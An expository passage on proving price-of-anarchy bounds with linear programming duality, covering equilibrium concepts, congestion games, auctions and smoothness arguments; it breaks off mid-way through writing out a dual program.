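# Proving price-of-anarchy bounds with linear programming and duality

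## Equilibria, the price of anarchy and linear programming duality

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members pursue their own interests without coordination. It compares the worst equilibrium of a game with the best outcome a central planner could impose. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in a 1999 paper. Economists had long known that equilibria can be wasteful, but had rarely tried to measure by how much.

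Braess's paradox is a standard example (Roughgarden, 2014, *Lectures Notes on Algorithmic Game Theory*). Drivers travel from a suburb to a train station by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes as many hours as the fraction of drivers on it. Traffic splits evenly, and everyone arrives after 90 minutes. Adding an instant link lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. Each driver does at least as well by taking the link, whatever the others do, so all of them take it. Each narrow road then takes an hour, and the trip takes two. A planner could still send half the drivers along each original route in 90 minutes, so the price of anarchy of the new network is 2 divided by 3/2, or 4/3.

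Computing the ratio for a single small network takes only arithmetic. Bounding it for every equilibrium of every game in an infinite class is much harder, because nobody can list the equilibria. Linear programming helps because equilibria satisfy linear inequalities, and because every linear program has a dual whose solutions prove bounds.

### Games, congestion games and auctions

A finite game has k players. Player i picks an action sᵢ from a finite set Sᵢ, and the list s = (s₁, …, sₖ) is the outcome. The notation (sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) stands for the outcome in which player i switches to sᵢ′ and the others keep their actions. In a cost game, player i has cost Cᵢ(s), which can depend on every player's action, and the total cost is C(s) = C₁(s) + … + Cₖ(s). In a payoff game, player i receives a utility uᵢ(s), and the planner wants to maximise the total welfare W(s).

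In a congestion game, a class that Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973, the players share a set E of resources, such as the roads of a network. An action is a subset of E, for instance a path. The load xₑ on resource e is the number of players using it, each of them pays cₑ(xₑ), and a player's cost is the sum over the resources she has chosen. Adding up by resource instead of by player gives

C(s) = Σₑ xₑ · cₑ(xₑ).

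Many results concern affine cost functions, which have the form cₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ with aₑ and bₑ non-negative.

This is the atomic version, in which every player is one indivisible unit. In a weighted game, players can have different sizes, and the load on a resource is the total size of the players using it. In a splittable game, a player can divide her traffic among several paths. A nonatomic game has a continuum of players, each a negligible part of the traffic, as in the commuter story.

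Auctions are payoff games. In the simplest case, a seller has one item, and bidder i has a value vᵢ, the most she would pay for it. She earns vᵢ − p if she wins at price p, and nothing if she loses. The highest bidder wins in both of the basic formats. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so bidders bid less than their values to earn something if they win. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2017) shows that two bidders with values drawn uniformly from [0, 1] each bid half their value in equilibrium. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the others do. Welfare in either format is the winner's value. It equals the bidders' utilities plus the seller's revenue, because the payment only moves money from the winner to the seller.

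### Four kinds of equilibrium

An outcome s is a pure Nash equilibrium of a cost game if no player can lower her cost by switching alone:

Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action sᵢ′.

For payoffs, the inequality is reversed. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure Nash equilibrium. Rosenthal showed that atomic congestion games with players of equal size always have one. Let Φ(s) be the sum over resources of cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ). When one player switches, Φ changes by exactly the change in her own cost, so no player can lower her cost by switching from an outcome that minimises Φ. The argument does not extend to weighted games, which can lack a pure equilibrium even with two players and quadratic costs.

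In a mixed Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, and no player can lower her expected cost by changing only her own strategy. Every finite game has such an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem, though finding one appears to be computationally intractable.

A correlated equilibrium does not require players to randomize independently. A mediator draws an outcome s from a publicly known distribution σ and privately tells each player her own part sᵢ. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player, knowing σ and her own recommendation, does best to follow it when the others follow theirs. For example, suppose two drivers meet at a crossing with a traffic light. Each driver's payoff is 1 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping, and −5 for a crash. If the light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green, the resulting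 distribution is a correlated equilibrium that no pair of independent random choices could reproduce.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is the most permissive of the four. A player must decide whether to deviate before she hears any recommendation, knowing only σ:

E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed action sᵢ′, with s drawn from σ.

Every pure Nash equilibrium is a mixed one, every mixed one is correlated, and every correlated one is coarse correlated. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows with a single game that all these inclusions are strict. In this game, four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and a resource with load x costs each of its users x.

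- The pure equilibria put the players on four different resources, and everyone pays 1.
- If each player picks a resource uniformly at random, the result is a mixed equilibrium with expected cost 3/2 each.
- Take the outcomes in which two players share one resource and the other two sit alone on two more. The uniform distribution over all of them is a correlated equilibrium, again with cost 3/2, and it is not mixed.
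- Now keep only those outcomes whose occupied resources are {0, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 5}. A player who commits to a fixed resource in advance still expects to pay 3/2, so the uniform distribution is coarse correlated. But a player who hears "resource 2" knows that resource 3 is empty, and would move there and pay 1. It is not a correlated equilibrium.

The total cost is 4 at a pure equilibrium, which is also the optimum, and 6 at the other three equilibria. Enlarging the set of equilibria can raise the cost of the worst one but never lower it.

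One good reason to prove bounds for coarse correlated equilibria is that they also cover the average outcome of players who use simple learning algorithms, even if their play never settles down. Suppose the players repeat a game for T rounds. A player's regret is her average cost minus the average cost of the best single action in hindsight, with everyone else's play unchanged. Several simple learning algorithms bring regret to zero or below as T grows, whatever the opponents do. If every player's regret vanishes, the uniform distribution over the rounds played so far satisfies the coarse correlated condition, up to an error that shrinks with T. Bounds of this kind matter in online advertising, where automated agents running such algorithms often do the bidding (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026, *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*).

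Both correlated notions are defined by conditions that are linear in the probabilities σ(s), since each condition compares two weighted sums of known costs. A linear program can therefore optimize over all such equilibria at once. This is not true of mixed equilibria, because players randomize independently and σ must be a product of their separate distributions, which is not a linear constraint.

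### The price of anarchy for costs and for welfare

In a cost game, the price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of an optimal outcome. It is at least 1, and larger is worse. In a payoff game, it is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal welfare, so it is at most 1, and smaller is worse. The price of anarchy of a class of games is the worst value over all games in the class. The value depends on the equilibrium concept, but a bound for coarse correlated equilibria also holds for pure Nash, mixed Nash and correlated equilibria.

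A guarantee is a bound that holds at every equilibrium of every game in the class. For costs it is an upper bound, for example that no equilibrium costs more than 5/2 times the optimum. For welfare it is a lower bound. *The Price of Anarchy of Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions* (Ahunbay and Vetta, 2020) proves that the price of anarchy is at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 for buyers with concave valuations, so every equilibrium achieves at least 63% of the optimal welfare. Some papers on auctions report the inverse ratio, optimal welfare over equilibrium welfare, which makes the guarantee an upper bound.

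A single game with a poor equilibrium gives a lower bound on the price of anarchy. No guarantee that covers the game can be better than its ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost, though other games may have worse ratios. Suppose two players each choose between a link with constant cost 2 and a link whose cost equals its load. If they use different links, the total cost is 3, which is optimal. If both use the second link, each has cost 2 and neither can lower it by switching, so this is an equilibrium with total cost 4. The ratio is 4/3, but 4/3 is not an upper bound for atomic routing with affine costs, because other games in that class have higher ratios.

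A worse case has four players and three junctions, u, v and w. The roads from u to v, u to w, v to w and w to v each have a cost equal to the number of players using them, and the roads back to u have zero cost. The players want to go from u to v, u to w, v to w and w to v, respectively. If all take the direct road, each has a cost of 1 and the total is 4. If all take the detour through the third junction, the first two have a cost of 3 each and the last two 2 each, for a total of 10. That is also an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy of this game is 10/4 = 5/2. A separate proof shows that no atomic congestion game with affine costs has a higher price of anarchy, so the bound of 5/2 is tight.

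It can take time for a proven guarantee to match the worst known example. For the single-item first-price auction with independent private values, Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos reported a guarantee of 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 in 2017, while the worst known example stood at about 0.87. Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu later proved a tight bound close to that example. Kroll and colleagues quote it as e²/(e² − 1) ≈ 1.157, the reciprocal of which is 1 − 1/e² ≈ 0.865.

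The examples that attain a guarantee tend to be fragile. In the four-player game, a player who switches from her detour to the direct road incurs exactly the same cost as before. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that when cost functions are convex and non-decreasing, every player in a game that attains the worst ratio of its class is indifferent between her equilibrium action and her action in an optimal outcome. If players strongly prefer their equilibrium actions, the equilibrium must be fairly efficient. A guarantee that covers every game in a class is therefore a poor estimate of the inefficiency in a typical one.

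### Duality on a program with two variables

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function of some variables, subject to linear constraints. Roughgarden (2016), in *Linear Programming Duality (Part 1)*, begins with this one:

maximise x₁ + x₂
subject to 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The constraints give upper bounds on the objective x₁ + x₂. Since the variables are non-negative, the first constraint gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, and the second gives the better bound x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1. Adding 1/7 of the first constraint to 3/7 of the second gives a still better bound, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2/7 + 3/7 = 5/7. The feasible point (3/7, 2/7) reaches this bound, so the maximum is 5/7.

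The search for the best multipliers is itself a linear program. Call them y₁ and y₂. They must be non-negative, or the inequalities would flip, and the combined left side must have a coefficient of at least 1 on each variable:

minimise 2y₁ + y₂
subject to 4y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1, y₁ + 2y₂ ≥ 1, and y₁, y₂ ≥ 0.

This program is the dual of the first, which is called the primal. In general, the primal maximises c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, and the dual minimises b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0. The dual has one variable for each primal constraint and one constraint for each primal variable.

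Weak duality is the statement that every feasible y bounds every feasible x. The proof takes one line:

c·x ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ b·y.

The first step uses Aᵀy ≥ c and x ≥ 0, and the last uses Ax ≤ b and y ≥ 0. When the primal is a minimisation, the directions reverse, and every feasible dual solution gives a lower bound. By strong duality, if both programs have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal, so the best possible bound can always be proved by adding up multiples of the constraints.

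By complementary slackness, feasible solutions x and y are both optimal exactly when two conditions hold (Roughgarden, 2016, *Linear Programming Duality (Part 2)*). Wherever a primal variable is non-zero, its dual constraint must be "tight", meaning that it holds with equality. Wherever a multiplier is non-zero, its primal constraint must be tight. These conditions are needed because the two ends of the line above are equal only if both inequalities hold with equality.

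Every inequality in the example is tight, so the example doesn't show the effect of slack. If the objective is changed to x₁ + 3x₂, the optimum moves to (0, 1/2), with value 3/2, and the best multipliers are 0 and 3/2. The first dual constraint is now 4·0 + 3/2 ≥ 1, which is slack, so x₁ is zero. Some programs for congestion games have one variable for each type of resource that a game might contain. By the same rule, a worst-case game can use only those types whose dual constraints are tight. The second condition also helps explain the indifference in the four-player game. If a proof of the tight bound puts a positive multiplier on a player's equilibrium inequality, that inequality must hold with equality in any game attaining the bound.

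### Dual certificates

To apply this to a cost game, one can write a program that maximises the equilibrium cost, with the optimal cost fixed at 1 and the equilibrium conditions as constraints. Any feasible dual solution gives an upper bound on the price of anarchy. For welfare, the program minimises the equilibrium welfare, and dual solutions give lower bounds. In both cases, primal solutions give bad examples, provided they describe real games. A second family of proofs applies duality to an easier version of the planner's problem and builds the multipliers from the costs or utilities at an equilibrium.

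A dual certificate is a feasible solution of the dual program, and its value is the bound it proves. In *The Limits of Smoothness*, Nadav and Roughgarden use the term for the multipliers on the equilibrium conditions. They note that, by strong duality, the method is complete for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, meaning that the price of anarchy of a game is at most p if and only if some certificate proves it.

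Checking a certificate takes much less work than finding one, because the checker doesn't have to solve either program or know the optimum. Suppose we are given the multipliers (1/5, 2/5) for the first program above. They are non-negative, and both 4/5 + 2/5 and 1/5 + 4/5 are at least 1. Their value is 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5, so 4/5 is a valid upper bound, though weaker than the 5/7 that the best multipliers give.

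For games, we must also check that every equilibrium in the class gives a feasible solution of the primal program. If the program also admits points that correspond to no equilibrium, the bound still holds but may not be tight. When the dual has infinitely many constraints, such as one for each pair of possible loads, they can't be checked one by one. The certificate is then a formula for the multipliers, and checking it means proving an algebraic inequality for all whole numbers. The proof is equally valid whether the formula came from a computer search or a guess.

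## Smoothness arguments

The simplest certificates use one equilibrium inequality per player. Fix an optimal outcome s*. At an equilibrium s, no player gains by switching alone to her part of s*. A smoothness argument puts the same multiplier on each of these inequalities and zero on all the others. Roughgarden formulated the method in general and showed that many earlier proofs fit it.

### The definition and the bound

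A cost game is (λ, μ)-smooth if every two outcomes s and s* satisfy

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The left side adds up costs from k different outcomes. In the first, player 1 has moved to her action in s* while everyone else stays at s. In the second, only player 2 has moved, and so on. The inequality limits how much the others' behaviour in s can hurt a player who makes such a move.

Suppose that a game is smooth with λ > 0 and μ < 1, that s is a pure Nash equilibrium, and that s* is optimal. Then:

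1. C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), by the definition of total cost.
2. Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), because no player can lower her cost by switching to s*ᵢ.
3. Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), by smoothness.

Together these give C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s). Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

Only step 2 uses the equilibrium. The robust price of anarchy is the smallest value of λ/(1 − μ) over all pairs (λ, μ) for which the game, or every game in a class, is smooth. It is the best bound that a smoothness argument can prove.

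For payoff games, the inequality is Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s), and the same steps show that an equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimal welfare. This bound holds even if the players' utilities add up to less than the welfare.

Adrian Vetta's utility games are an example. Firms choose where to open facilities, and welfare depends on the set of open locations. An extra location never lowers welfare, and it adds less when more are already open. Each firm earns at least what its facilities add to welfare. If firm i switches to its locations in s*, it earns at least what those locations add to the other firms' facilities in s. By diminishing returns, this is at least what they would add to the larger set of all facilities in s and the optimal locations of firms 1 to i − 1. Summed over the firms, these additions telescope to the welfare of s and s* combined minus W(s), which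 is at least W(s*) − W(s). The game is therefore (1, 1)-smooth, so every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare.

### Randomised equilibria and learning

The definition asks for more than the proof above needs, because the inequality must hold at every outcome s and the proof applies it only at equilibria. The extra strength lets the bound carry over to randomised play. Let σ be a coarse correlated equilibrium, and take expectations with s drawn from σ:

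E[C(s)] = Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·E[C(s)].

The first inequality is the coarse correlated condition, applied once to each player with the fixed action s*ᵢ. The second applies smoothness to each outcome that σ can produce, whether or not that outcome is an equilibrium. Rearranging gives the same ratio λ/(1 − μ) as before. This is Roughgarden's extension theorem, by which a smoothness bound for pure equilibria holds unchanged for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. The bound also holds for a somewhat larger set of distributions, since the proof uses only the sum of the players' conditions.

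The theorem requires s*ᵢ to be the same for every s. Some proofs for pure equilibria use a deviation that depends on the other players' strategies in s. A player who knows only σ can't carry out such a deviation, so those proofs don't extend.

For players who learn over T rounds, let δᵢᵗ be the amount that player i would have saved in round t by playing s*ᵢ. Repeating the three steps with these savings included gives

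C(sᵗ) ≤ (λ·C(s*) + Σᵢ δᵢᵗ)/(1 − μ).

A player's average saving from always playing s*ᵢ instead is at most her regret, because s*ᵢ is one of the fixed actions against which regret is measured. If regret vanishes, the average cost per round is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus an error that shrinks as T grows.

The bound also weakens gradually when players are only approximately at equilibrium. If no player can cut her cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε, that factor appears in step 2, and the ratio becomes (1 + ε)λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε)), as long as the denominator is positive. The proof does not require a pure equilibrium to exist, so it also gives useful bounds for weighted congestion games, some of which have no pure equilibrium.

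### The inequality behind 5/2

For congestion games with affine costs, smoothness reduces to an inequality about whole numbers, due to George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias:

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x² for all non-negative integers x and y.

Multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side, the claim is that 5y² + x² − 3xy − 3y is never negative.

- If y = 0, the expression is x².
- If y = 1, it is x² − 3x + 2 = (x − 1)(x − 2). This is negative only for x strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no integers.
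- If y ≥ 2, the expression is smallest at x = 3y/2, where it equals (11/4)y² − 3y. That is positive for every y ≥ 2.

Now let xₑ and x*ₑ be the loads on resource e in s and s*. A player who switches to s*ᵢ finds at most xₑ + 1 users, including herself, on each resource she moves to. Exactly x*ₑ players have resource e in their optimal action. Therefore

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ Σₑ x*ₑ(aₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑ).

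Applying the inequality with y = x*ₑ and x = xₑ bounds the part that involves aₑ by aₑ((5/3)x*ₑ² + (1/3)xₑ²). The remaining part, bₑx*ₑ, is at most (5/3)bₑx*ₑ + (1/3)bₑxₑ. Adding these up gives

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ (5/3)·C(s*) + (1/3)·C(s).

So every such game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and the guarantee is (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

The four-player game on the junctions u, v and w attains this bound. Its optimal outcome puts one player on each costly road, and its bad equilibrium puts two players on each of two of these roads and one on each of the other two. The pairs (y, x) are (1, 2) and (1, 1), exactly the cases where the whole-number inequality holds with equality. The deviations cost 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, which equals (5/3)·4 + (1/3)·10.

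The values 5/3 and 1/3 come from the same two cases. The pair (1, 1) requires λ + μ ≥ 2, and (1, 2) requires λ + 4μ ≥ 3. The ratio λ/(1 − μ) falls as μ decreases along the line λ + μ = 2 and as μ increases along the line λ + 4μ = 3, so it is smallest where the lines cross, at (λ, μ) = (5/3, 1/3).

Other models change the left side of the inequality. In a nonatomic game, a single driver adds nothing to the load, so the "+1" disappears. The inequality yx ≤ y² + x²/4 is then enough, and it holds for all real numbers because (y − x/2)² ≥ 0. This gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the bound is 4/3, the ratio in Braess's network. With weighted players, the left side becomes y(x + y), and the best bound is (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618.

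A variant of the argument shows that, with affine costs, the total cost of an equilibrium s is at most that of an optimal routing ŝ of two copies of every player. Using each player's equilibrium condition once for each copy gives 2·C(s) ≤ (5/3)·C(ŝ) + (1/3)·C(s), which simplifies to C(s) ≤ C(ŝ).

### Completeness for congestion games

Smoothness arguments use little of the equilibrium condition, yet Roughgarden proved that no other argument can give better bounds for pure equilibria across a whole class of congestion games. Each class consists of all congestion games whose resource costs come from a given set of non-negative, non-decreasing functions. The worst ratio at a pure Nash equilibrium, over all games in the class, equals the best bound that smoothness can prove. The worst ratio is therefore the same for all four kinds of equilibrium.

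The proof builds bad games out of the constraints on λ and μ. For a general set of cost functions, these constraints are

c(x + 1)·y ≤ λ·c(y)·y + μ·c(x)·x

for every function c in the set and all integers x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. Each one confines (λ, μ) to one side of a line. Apart from some edge cases that Roughgarden treats separately, the best pair lies where two of these lines cross, as in the affine case. Each of the two constraints supplies a cost function c, an equilibrium load x and an optimal load y.

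The game has two cycles of resources, one for each constraint. Each player has two strategies. The first covers x consecutive resources on each cycle and the second covers y, where x and y depend on the cycle. The starting points rotate from player to player, so the loads are even. Roughgarden scales the costs on the two cycles so that each player is indifferent between her strategies when everyone plays the first. All the inequalities in the smoothness proof then hold with equality, and the ratio is exactly λ/(1 − μ). For affine costs, the construction gives a game with only three players and a ratio of 5/2.

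Completeness is a property of the whole class, and it can fail for a single game or when the players' strategies are restricted. If each player uses exactly one resource, all players have the same choices, and costs are affine, the worst ratio at a pure equilibrium is 4/3. But the game with four players and six resources described earlier belongs to this restricted class, and its mixed equilibrium has cost 6 against an optimum of 4. Smoothness bounds also apply to mixed equilibria, so no smoothness bound for this class can be below 3/2. The known proofs of 4/3 use further facts about pure equilibria, such as that they minimise the potential Φ in these games.

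Network formation games, in which players build links and have infinite cost if the network is disconnected, are not smooth for any finite λ and μ. If one player switches to her optimal links while the others keep theirs, the network can become disconnected, which makes the left side of the smoothness inequality infinite. Bounds for pure equilibria still exist, and their proofs use deviations that depend on the links the other players have built.

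### Auctions

In an auction, a bidder may have little to gain from a deviation because the current price is high. A high price is revenue for the seller, and revenue is part of welfare. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, built a definition around this trade-off. An auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all values of the bidders and all current bids b, there are possibly random bids b*ᵢ such that

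Σᵢ uᵢ(b*ᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·OPT − μ·R(b),

where OPT is the optimal welfare and R(b) is the revenue. At an equilibrium b, the bidders' utilities are at least the left side. Adding the revenue to both sides gives

W(b) = Σᵢ uᵢ(b) + R(b) ≥ λ·OPT + (1 − μ)·R(b).

If μ ≤ 1, the last term is non-negative, so welfare is at least λ·OPT. If μ > 1, we need an upper bound on revenue. Bidders can always stay out, so their utilities at equilibrium are non-negative and R(b) ≤ W(b). Substituting this gives W(b) ≥ (λ/μ)·OPT. In both cases, welfare is at least λ/max{1, μ} times OPT.

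Syrgkanis and Tardos let the deviation b*ᵢ depend on bidder i's own current bid, which helps them analyze sequential auctions. The guarantee then holds for correlated equilibria, and it extends to coarse correlated equilibria if b*ᵢ does not depend on any current bids.

For a first-price auction of one item, Roughgarden and colleagues consider a bidder who bids half her value v. If she wins, she earns v/2. If she loses, she earns nothing, and the price p is at least v/2. Either way she earns at least v/2 − p, so the auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth and the guarantee is 1/2.

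A random bid does better. Let the bidder with the highest value v draw her bid x from the density 1/(v − x) on the interval from 0 to (1 − 1/e)v. The density integrates to ln(v/(v/e)) = 1, as it should. If the highest competing bid is p, she wins when x > p and then earns v − x. This margin cancels the density, and her expected utility is

∫ (v − x)·1/(v − x) dx = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

where the integral runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. If p lies above that range she earns zero, which is more than the formula gives. The other bidders deviate to a bid of zero and earn at least zero. Since p is at most the revenue, the auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth.

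None of these deviations depends on the current bids, so the argument applies to any coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the highest-value bidder's expected utility is at least (1 − 1/e)v − E[R(b)], and each other bidder's is at least zero. Adding the expected revenue to these utilities gives an expected welfare of at least (1 − 1/e)v, or about 63% of the optimum.

An example with two bidders, whose values are 1 and 0, shows that this bound is tight. Let both always submit the same random bid, which is at most x with probability F(x) = (1/e)/(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e. The bidder with value 0 wins ties at zero, which occur with probability 1/e, and the bidder with value 1 wins all other ties. The bidder with value 1 earns 1/e on average. If she switched to a fixed positive bid x in that range, she would win with probability F(x) and still earn (1 − x)·F(x) = 1/e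 on average, and higher bids would earn less. The other bidder earns nothing and cannot earn more. The bidder with value 1 wins with probability 1 − 1/e, so expected welfare is 1 − 1/e, while the optimum is 1.

This equilibrium is artificial because the bidder with value 0 regularly bids more than the item is worth to her, and neither bidder can react to the bid she is about to make. If the high-value bidder learned that the common bid was zero, she would raise hers slightly and win. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, prove that when bidders know each other's values, every correlated equilibrium gives the item to a bidder who values it most. They also show that if nobody bids above her value, the exact fraction for coarse correlated equilibria rises to about 0.813.

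Second-price auctions are not smooth. Suppose one bidder has value 1 and bids 0, while another has value 0 and bids 1. The second bidder wins and pays nothing, and the first would have to pay 1 to outbid her. This is an equilibrium with zero welfare. Smoothness requires that bids high enough to deter deviations also produce revenue, but here the high bid deters the first bidder without producing any. Guarantees for this format need a ban on overbidding.

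Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that running (λ, μ)-smooth auctions simultaneously gives a (λ, μ)-smooth auction, provided each bidder's valuation is the maximum of several additive functions. This class includes all valuations with diminishing returns. (For the wider class of subadditive valuations, other methods give better bounds.) Simultaneous first-price auctions therefore keep the guarantee of 1 − 1/e, and here the bound is tight even for mixed Nash equilibria. In a 1979 example by Richard Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Robert Weber, n bidders each want one of n identical items and may bid on only one. In equilibrium each bidder picks an item at random, so a given item receives no bid with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1/e as n grows.

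### Private information

Bidders usually don't know each other's values. In the standard model, each value comes from a commonly known distribution, and a strategy is a rule that turns a bidder's value into a bid. The strategies form a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if each bidder's bid maximises her expected utility, given her own value and the others' strategies.

The deviation b*ᵢ in the smoothness proof can depend on everyone's values, but bidder i now knows only her own. In the first-price auction, for example, she needs to know whether her value is the highest. She can instead draw imaginary values w₋ᵢ for the others from the known distributions and bid b*ᵢ(vᵢ, w₋ᵢ), where vᵢ is her own value. At equilibrium, this deviation can't increase her expected utility.

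If values are independent, (vᵢ, w₋ᵢ) is an ordinary draw from the joint distribution, and it is independent of the other bidders' actual bids. Her expected utility from the deviation is therefore the same as if one profile w determined the deviations and a separate, independent profile v determined the current bids. This holds for every bidder with the same two profiles. Smoothness, applied to the values w and the bids s(v), shows that the deviation utilities add up to at least

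λ·E[OPT(w)] − μ·E[R(s(v))].

Since w and v have the same distribution, E[OPT(w)] is the expected optimal welfare. Adding the revenue gives the guarantee λ/max{1, μ} for every Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

Cost games need a slightly stronger condition. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) requires the smoothness inequality to hold even when the players have different private types in s than in s*. Routing games with private origins and destinations satisfy this condition because the proof of the 5/2 bound compares loads road by road and doesn't assume that the two sets of paths have the same endpoints. So the bound holds whenever each player's endpoints are independent of the other players' endpoints.

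When types are correlated, the argument fails at the step that replaces the players' separate guesses with two profiles. Player i's type now carries information about the others' types, and so about their current actions. The profile she imagines is therefore no longer independent of what the others are doing, and because this dependence differs from player to player, no single pair of profiles fits all the deviations.

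The guarantee can also fail. In an example of Roughgarden's, n players choose among n + √n roads, each with a cost equal to its load. Nature picks √n roads at random to be common to all players and gives each player one of the remaining roads as her own. Each player knows which √n + 1 roads are open to her, but not which one is hers alone. If all players took their own roads, the total cost would be n. Since the roads look alike, choosing uniformly at random is an equilibrium. Almost all players then end up on common roads with about √n users each, so the total cost is about n√n. With 10,000 players, the equilibrium costs about 100 times the optimum, although the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth.

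The single-item first-price auction avoids this problem because each bidder's deviation can be made to depend on her own value alone. Let every bidder, whatever her rank, draw a bid from the density above using her own value vᵢ. Each earns at least zero, and the one with the highest value earns at least (1 − 1/e)vᵢ − p. No bidder has to guess the others' values, so the guarantee of 1 − 1/e also holds when values are correlated. Vasilis Syrgkanis found an example that attains it.

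### The exact value for independent bidders

First-price auctions do better than 1 − 1/e at Bayes–Nash equilibria when values are independent. Darrell Hoy, Samuel Taggart and Zihe Wang combined smoothness with other arguments to prove a guarantee of 0.743. Jin and Lu then proved the tight bound, 1 − 1/e² ≈ 0.865, in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022).

Jin and Lu's proof uses much more of the equilibrium condition. A bidder with value v who bids b earns (v − b)·G(b) on average, where G(b) is the probability that all other bids are lower. The derivative is zero at her best bid, so v = b + G(b)/G′(b). The bid distributions therefore determine the values, and Jin and Lu search over bid distributions. They transform an arbitrary auction step by step, never raising its efficiency, until only one family remains. In the worst case, one bidder always has value 1 and competes with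 many bidders who each have a negligible chance of winning. The highest value among these other bidders never exceeds 1 − 2/e² ≈ 0.73, but together they win often enough to reduce welfare by 13.5%.

A second paper, Jin and Lu (2022), in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction*, collects the exact fractions for the single-item auction when bidders may bid above their values:

| Equilibrium | Known values | Independent private values | Correlated private values |
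|---|---|---|---|
| Nash or Bayes–Nash | 1 | 1 − 1/e² ≈ 0.865 | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 |
| Correlated | 1 | between 0.632 and 0.865 (open in 2022) | 1 − 1/e |
| Coarse correlated | 1 − 1/e | 1 − 1/e | 1 − 1/e |

In this auction, a smoothness proof whose deviations ignore the current bids also applies to the coarse correlated equilibrium with values 1 and 0, so it cannot prove a bound above 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. When bidders reach a Bayes–Nash equilibrium with independent values, the welfare guarantee is about 0.865, which is 23 percentage points higher. The correct guarantee is 1 − 1/e if bidders are known only to have vanishing regret, unless something rules out overbidding.

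The welfare loss at Bayes–Nash equilibria can persist even when bidders have no other equilibrium to play. Jin and Lu alter the worst-case auction slightly so that the inefficient equilibrium is the only one, and its welfare can still be arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e² of the optimum.

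## Linear programs over equilibrium distributions

A smoothness proof adds up only one equilibrium condition per player. In 2010, Nadav and Roughgarden worked out how this limits the bounds by writing the search for the worst equilibrium of a fixed game as a linear program. The variables are the probabilities of the outcomes, and solving the dual program gives the best proof.

### The program and its dual

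Fix a cost game with positive costs and an optimal outcome s*. For player i and action a, let

gᵢ(a, s) = Cᵢ(s) − Cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)

be the amount she would save by switching to a when the outcome is s. It is negative if the switch would cost her more. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no fixed action saves a player anything on average, so the worst such equilibrium solves this program:

maximise Σₛ σ(s)·C(s)/C(s*)
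subject to Σₛ σ(s) = 1,
Σₛ σ(s)·gᵢ(a, s) ≤ 0 for every player i and action a,
and σ(s) ≥ 0 for every outcome s.

The equilibrium conditions are homogeneous, meaning that their right-hand sides are zero. The savings are known numbers because the game is fixed. (Programs that also vary the game need different variables.)

For the dual, attach a multiplier p to the first constraint and a multiplier zᵢ(a) ≥ 0 to each equilibrium condition. Every outcome then gives one dual constraint. After multiplying through by C(s*) and rescaling the zᵢ(a), the dual is

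minimise p
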